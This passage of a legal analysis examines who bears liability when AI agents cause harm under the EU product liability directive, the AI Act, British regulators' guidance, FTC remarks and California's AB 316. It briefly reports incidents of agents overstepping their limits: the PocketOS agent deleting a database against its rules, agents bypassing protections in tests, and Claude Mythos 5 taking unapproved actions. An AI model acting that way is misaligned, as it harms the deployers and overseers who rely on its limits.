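| Model company | Supplier of a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model; anything else its agreement with the integrator requires | Yes, if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
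| Clinic | Deployer | Logs it controls for at least six months | Yes, under national law, usually by proving negligence or breach of contract |

If the clinic had offered the agent under its own name, it could be the provider under the AI Act and might also count as a manufacturer under the directive.

#### From the message to a claim

The patient's lawyer could first present the message, the appointment and the diagnosis, which should make the claim plausible. A court could then order the integrator to disclose its instructions, logs and test results. If the integrator refused, the court would presume a defect. This kind of injury is typical of delayed treatment for a clot, so the court would probably presume causation as well. The integrator could still try to show that the clot would have reached the lung before even a same-day appointment.

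The patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible, but the companies may be free to delete their logs after six months. If the logs are deleted before the patient sues, the companies cannot disclose them, and the patient might have to rely on the weaker presumption for technically difficult cases. The clinic and the integrator should therefore preserve the logs as soon as they learn of the injury.

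The model company couldn't avoid liability by showing that its model was sound when the integrator launched the agent, because the directive removes that defence for defects caused by updates under the manufacturer's control. It would have a better argument if the integrator's design or instructions had caused the problem. The integrator couldn't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the clinic's decision about the nurse.

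#### Who recovers from whom

Suppose the patient's losses come to €200,000. In a later dispute between the companies, a court attributes 50% to the integrator, 30% to the model company and 20% to the clinic. The integrator's contract with the model company caps the model company's liability at one year's fees, or €12,000.

If the patient sues the integrator, the integrator pays €200,000. It recovers €40,000 from the clinic, assuming national law allows this, but only €12,000 of the model company's €60,000 share. The integrator therefore loses €148,000 instead of €100,000.

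If the patient sues the model company instead, that company pays the €200,000 and recovers €100,000 from the integrator and €40,000 from the clinic. It bears its full €60,000 share, because the cap does not limit the patient's claim. The patient's choice of defendant therefore raises the model company's loss from €12,000 to €60,000 on the same facts. A well-advised model company would probably also ask the integrator to promise to reimburse it for such claims. Whether these terms hold would depend on national contract law, since the directive leaves recourse largely to the member states.

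### Britain: existing law applied to agents

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its product liability law still follows the 1985 directive that the EU is replacing. It is unclear whether that law covers software sold on its own, so the patient might have to prove that one of the companies was negligent, without the help of the new European presumptions.

British regulators have instead explained how existing rules apply to agents. Four of them, covering data protection, competition, communications and finance, cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper in which the forum called for auditable records, clear thresholds for referring decisions to people, and real human involvement in significant decisions rather than "rubber-stamping". These recommendations resemble Articles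 12 and 26 of the AI Act, but the forum's paper doesn't cover how contracts should divide responsibility between suppliers and deployers.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, went further in October. It had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. It had not found anyone in breach. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes the regulator's view that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also invited evidence for a statutory code on agents and acknowledged that current ways of training models are hard to reconcile with data protection law.

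This approach lets British regulators act before a new law is ready, whereas the European duties on high-risk systems are still a year or more away. But data protection law applies only to personal data, so it would offer little help to a company like PocketOS that wanted its suppliers to explain a deletion.

### The FTC chair on "rogue" agents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. On 25 September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event that people should stop describing agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him comparing agents to tools. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson added that when companies had said systems escaped human control, audit trails later showed that the systems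 had followed instructions.

The remarks sensibly reject autonomy as an excuse, but they fit some incidents badly. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, and nobody approved some of what Claude Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. A company may still be responsible in such cases, but for granting too much access or selling an unreliable product rather than for instructing the agent to do what it did.

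*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) makes a similar point about PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given. Brinsa separates the developer's instructions and design, the deployer's permissions and the user's request, any of which may contribute to the harm. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly merges two customers' records. The developer would answer for faulty merging software, and the deployer for letting the agent change records without review.

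Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard" for detailed logs. That seems premature because, as Brinsa points out, the remarks were not a rule or a court decision. Ferguson has also taken a narrow view of suppliers' liability. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and argued that a supplier should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool illegally. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

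The FTC may soon have better evidence. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which has investigated incidents for both companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that American hacking laws fit agents poorly because they require a person to have gained access intentionally.

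### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the booking agent had injured a patient in San Diego, the model company, the integrator and the clinic would all lose that defence.

The companies would keep most other defenses. Each could still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the injury or blame another company. AB 316 stops companies from assigning a share of responsibility to the software, but it doesn't divide responsibility among them. It also lacks the European presumptions, so the patient would have to use discovery to find out what had happened. That could be difficult, as it was for the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*.

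### Should deployers or suppliers bear the loss?

The argument for holding deployers responsible starts with their control over how the agent is used. The clinic knows its patients, chooses what the agent may do and can put a nurse in charge of doubtful cases. A model company cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and it might refuse to serve hospitals if it were liable for all of them. Deployers that expect to be liable also have a reason to choose safer products and read the documentation.

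A deployer can guard only against risks it can discover, and a clinic, for example, cannot inspect a model's weights or test every update. A supplier usually has the evidence needed to find a fault and can often fix it once for all its customers.

Suppose a fault in a model costs 1,000 clinics an average of €5,000 each a year, or €5 million in total. The clinics could protect themselves for €4,000 each, or €4 million in total, but it would be cheaper for the model company to fix the fault for €2 million a year. If its contracts limit its liability to €1,000 per clinic a year, however, the fault costs the company only €1 million, so it has no financial reason to fix it. The clinics then either spend €4 million on protection, twice the cost of the fix, or accept the remaining losses.

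Such caps are common. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* warns manufacturers that AI vendors typically limit their liability to the fees paid, often one year's subscription, and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. One bad decision by an agent can cost many times that amount. A cap has a legitimate purpose, because a vendor that charges €12,000 a year can't insure every customer against unlimited losses. But a cap is harder to justify when the vendor knew about the fault or was the only party that could have fixed it.

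The European approach seems better than relying on either side alone. An injured person can recover full compensation from one company without first working out each company's share. But the directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of harm. Even a business as small as PocketOS can normally rely only on its contract and national law if its agent deletes its records or overspends its money.

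Foley & Lardner advises such customers to negotiate higher caps, access to decision logs and the vendor's cooperation with audits. A large manufacturer may get these terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard contract. If that contract gives the clinic no right to the logs, it may be unable to prove that the vendor was at fault, and so may not recover even the capped amount.
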